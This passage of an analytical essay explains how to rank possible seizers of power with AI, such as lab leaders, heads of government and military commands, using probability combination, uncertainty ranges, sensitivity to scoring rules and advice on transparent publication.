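1 − 0.93⁵ = 0.30

So the head of government is the most dangerous individual on the list, but lab leaders are the most dangerous class. Deciding whom to watch requires the risk figure for each individual, while writing rules for every lab requires the figure for the whole class.

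The five leaders' chances may not be independent. If one weak law meant that they would all succeed or all fail, the total could be as low as 0.07. If one leader's success would prevent the others from succeeding, the total could be as much as 0.35. Giving the leaders equal scores is also doubtful, since only one lab can have the best model. If the leading lab's leader scores 0.07 and the other four score 0.02 each, the total is 0.14 assuming independence, barely above the head of government's score.

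The comparison also has to cover the same territory for both groups. Five lab leaders might operate worldwide, but one head of government runs only one country. Five heads of government at 0.125 each would give a combined 0.49.

Published estimates often cover a class of people, and readers can easily mistake them for estimates about one person. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) gives the guesses of the team at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The team puts the chance that some chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. If there were five chief executives with equal and independent chances, each would have a 0.4% to 4.4% chance. Giving each of them the full 20% would imply a 67% chance that at least one becomes dictator.

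The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also forecasts how many of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two will and a 5% chance that at least three will. If the eight were equally at risk and independent, a 12% chance for each would give about 25% and 6%, close to the survey's figures. But that 12% is an average over very different countries, and it doesn't show whether a president, a general or a company would be responsible.

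### Ranges instead of single scores

Even after an audit, a motive score of 0.15 suggests more precision than anyone has. The next check replaces each score with a range and looks at how often the order changes:

1. Choose a range for every score, and say how likely the values within it are.
2. Draw one value at random for each score.
3. Apply the combination rule and write down the order of the actors.
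4. Repeat a few thousand times.
5. Report the share of the draws in which each actor came first, second and so on.

Where scores tend to rise and fall together, the analyst should draw them together.

The ranges should probably be wide. The National Research Council found that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not uncommon in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards, where the data are far better than for coups. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' probabilities for political events tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

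In the table below, each score from the invented example has a low, a middle and a high value, all equally likely. The lab leader's low values for means and opportunity come from the rescoring.

| Role | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader | 0.70, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 |
| Military command | 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |
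| Head of government | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 |
| Small extremist group | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.85, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 |

With only three values per score, there are 531,441 combinations, few enough to count them all instead of drawing at random. Multiplying the scores puts the head of government first in 61% of combinations, the lab leader in 32%, the military command in 7% and the extremists in none. With 5,000 random draws, these shares would typically be off by less than one percentage point.

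The 61% is how confident the analyst can be that the head of government ranks first, if the ranges are right. It is not the head of government's chance of seizing power. To rank actors by their expected chance, the analyst averages each actor's products over all the draws, which gives the head of government 0.125, the lab leader 0.096 and the military command 0.041. The lab leader's figure is higher than the original 0.071 mainly because the motive range extends much further above the original estimate than below it.

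Most of the doubt about the ranking comes from the lab leader's motive score. With that score fixed at 0.05, the lab leader comes first in under 1% of combinations. At 0.15 the share is 18%, and at 0.45 it is 78%. More research on chief executives' intentions would therefore do more to settle the ranking than better estimates of their computing power. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed this kind of analysis for scores that combine several measures.

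Makers of country rankings already publish this kind of uncertainty. For the Global Innovation Index, Lagüera González and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations that varied the weights, the treatment of missing data and the choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging. They report a 90% interval for every rank. The interval is less than 10 places wide for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 for seven, including Brunei, which is ranked 88th with an interval 33 places wide. Before 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. The auditors credit most of the improvement to stricter rules about how much data an economy needs to be included. An analyst could likewise leave an actor unranked when too little is known about it.

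Errors in the data alone can change ranks substantially. *csranks (2024)*, which describes software for calculating confidence intervals for ranks, puts the United Kingdom's true rank in a 2018 international mathematics test between 7 and 23, with about 95% confidence. The ranks were more certain at the top and bottom of the table than in the middle. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets (2025)* recommends intervals to avoid "the false certainty of exact ranks".

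### Positions that survive a change of rule

Lagüera González and colleagues found that switching to a geometric average had little effect on most economies. That gives no reason to expect the same when ranking possible coup-makers, because the parts of this index, like those of V-Dem's, are closely correlated. A single dimension captures 80% of the variation in the economy index's five input pillars, which include institutions and infrastructure.

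The last check therefore reruns the simulation under several rules. The table gives the share of combinations in which the first actor in each pair ranks above the second, counting each tie as half.

| Pair | Product | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government above lab leader | 66% | 40% | 79% |
| Head of government above military command | 88% | 42% | 100% |
| Lab leader above military command | 72% | 52% | 78% |
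| Military command above extremists | 93% | 92% | 74% |

Only the last pair's order is fairly safe under all three rules. The head of government's lead over both the lab leader and the military command depends on the rule. In the third pair, the lab leader ranked above the military command under every rule on the original single scores, but the average hardly separates the two once the scores have ranges.

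A stricter test is to rank one actor above another only when their ranges don't overlap. In *Uncertainty in Ranking*, Rising (2021) shows how intervals like these produce a partial order, in which only some pairs have a definite order. When the scores are multiplied, the head of government's total is never below 0.031 and the extremists' is never above 0.021, so the head of government definitely ranks higher. The other five pairs overlap. This test is probably too strict for deciding where to spend money, but it shows how little of the order is certain.

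*A non-simplistic approach to composite indicators and rankings* instead pools the rules by calculating many versions of an index with different weights and formulas, then ranking countries by how often they take each position. Pooling suits a subject like sustainability, where nobody can say which formula is correct, but it is less suitable here because the product and the average are used to answer different questions. It is better to print their results side by side.

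### What to publish

A published ranking should include enough detail for a reader to rebuild it and disagree with a particular number. The analyst should specify the period, the event, and whether each entry is a person, an office or a class. They should give the range and evidence for every score, and mark any low score that reflects a lack of information. They should also state the rule for combining scores, explain why they chose it, and show whether and how the order changes under other rules.

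The ranking should also come with a record of where the experts disagreed. The National Research Council recommended that the Department of Homeland Security document its experts' assumptions about intent and capability, test them, and track how often they prove right. It also wanted the department to record dissenting views and explain whether they came from different information or different assumptions. If two experts put a general's motive at 0.02 and a third puts it at 0.4, the average is about 0.15, an estimate none of them gave.

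Outside review helps too. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has audited the Global Innovation Index for 15 years in a row, and the index's developers have changed their methods in response.

Publishing a motive score for a named person comes close to accusing them. An analyst could instead publish scores for offices and keep the names in a restricted version, as long as they disclose this in the public version.

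### Signs of a rule chosen to fit the answer

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that people can misuse an index "to support a desired policy", and advises settling questions of method openly before building one. A government that wants to take over AI companies would like a ranking with lab leaders at the top, and a company resisting regulation would prefer one with the head of government there. These preferences are reasons to check when the analyst chose the rule, though they don't make a ranking wrong. An analyst who chose the rule by comparing invented actors, before scoring any real ones, could not have known whom it would favour.

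A result that appears only under unusual weights is another warning sign. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis can find such cases. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) explains that the method draws weights at random thousands of times and records how often each alternative takes each rank. The method also averages the weights that put a given alternative first, which shows how much someone would have to believe each criterion matters to defend that result.

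When the original scores are combined in a weighted sum and every split of the weights is equally likely, the lab leader comes first 36% of the time, the extremists 29%, the military command 28% and the head of government 7%. The weights that put the head of government first average 0.17 for means, 0.39 for motive and 0.44 for opportunity. An analyst who used weights like these would have to justify counting means, such as an army or the best AI, less than half as much as motive.

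*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) used the same technique on an index that ranks 62 countries by their AI capacity, partly because countries that feel disadvantaged can dispute any fixed set of weights. Pelegrina and Pelissari's extension deliberately tilts the results by giving more influence to simulated rankings that treat social groups more evenly. Because they state this aim openly, a reader who rejects it can remove the adjustment.

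An analyst may also treat equal ignorance about two roles unequally, which is harder to spot. If an analyst knows nothing about the motives of lab leaders or generals, but gives the lab leaders a cautious average of 0.10 and the generals a most likely value of 0.01, the lab leaders' totals come out ten times higher for no reason to do with the actors. Comparing all the lab leaders as a class with a single general can also skew the ranking. A reader can test for both problems by treating the two roles the same way and seeing whether the order changes.
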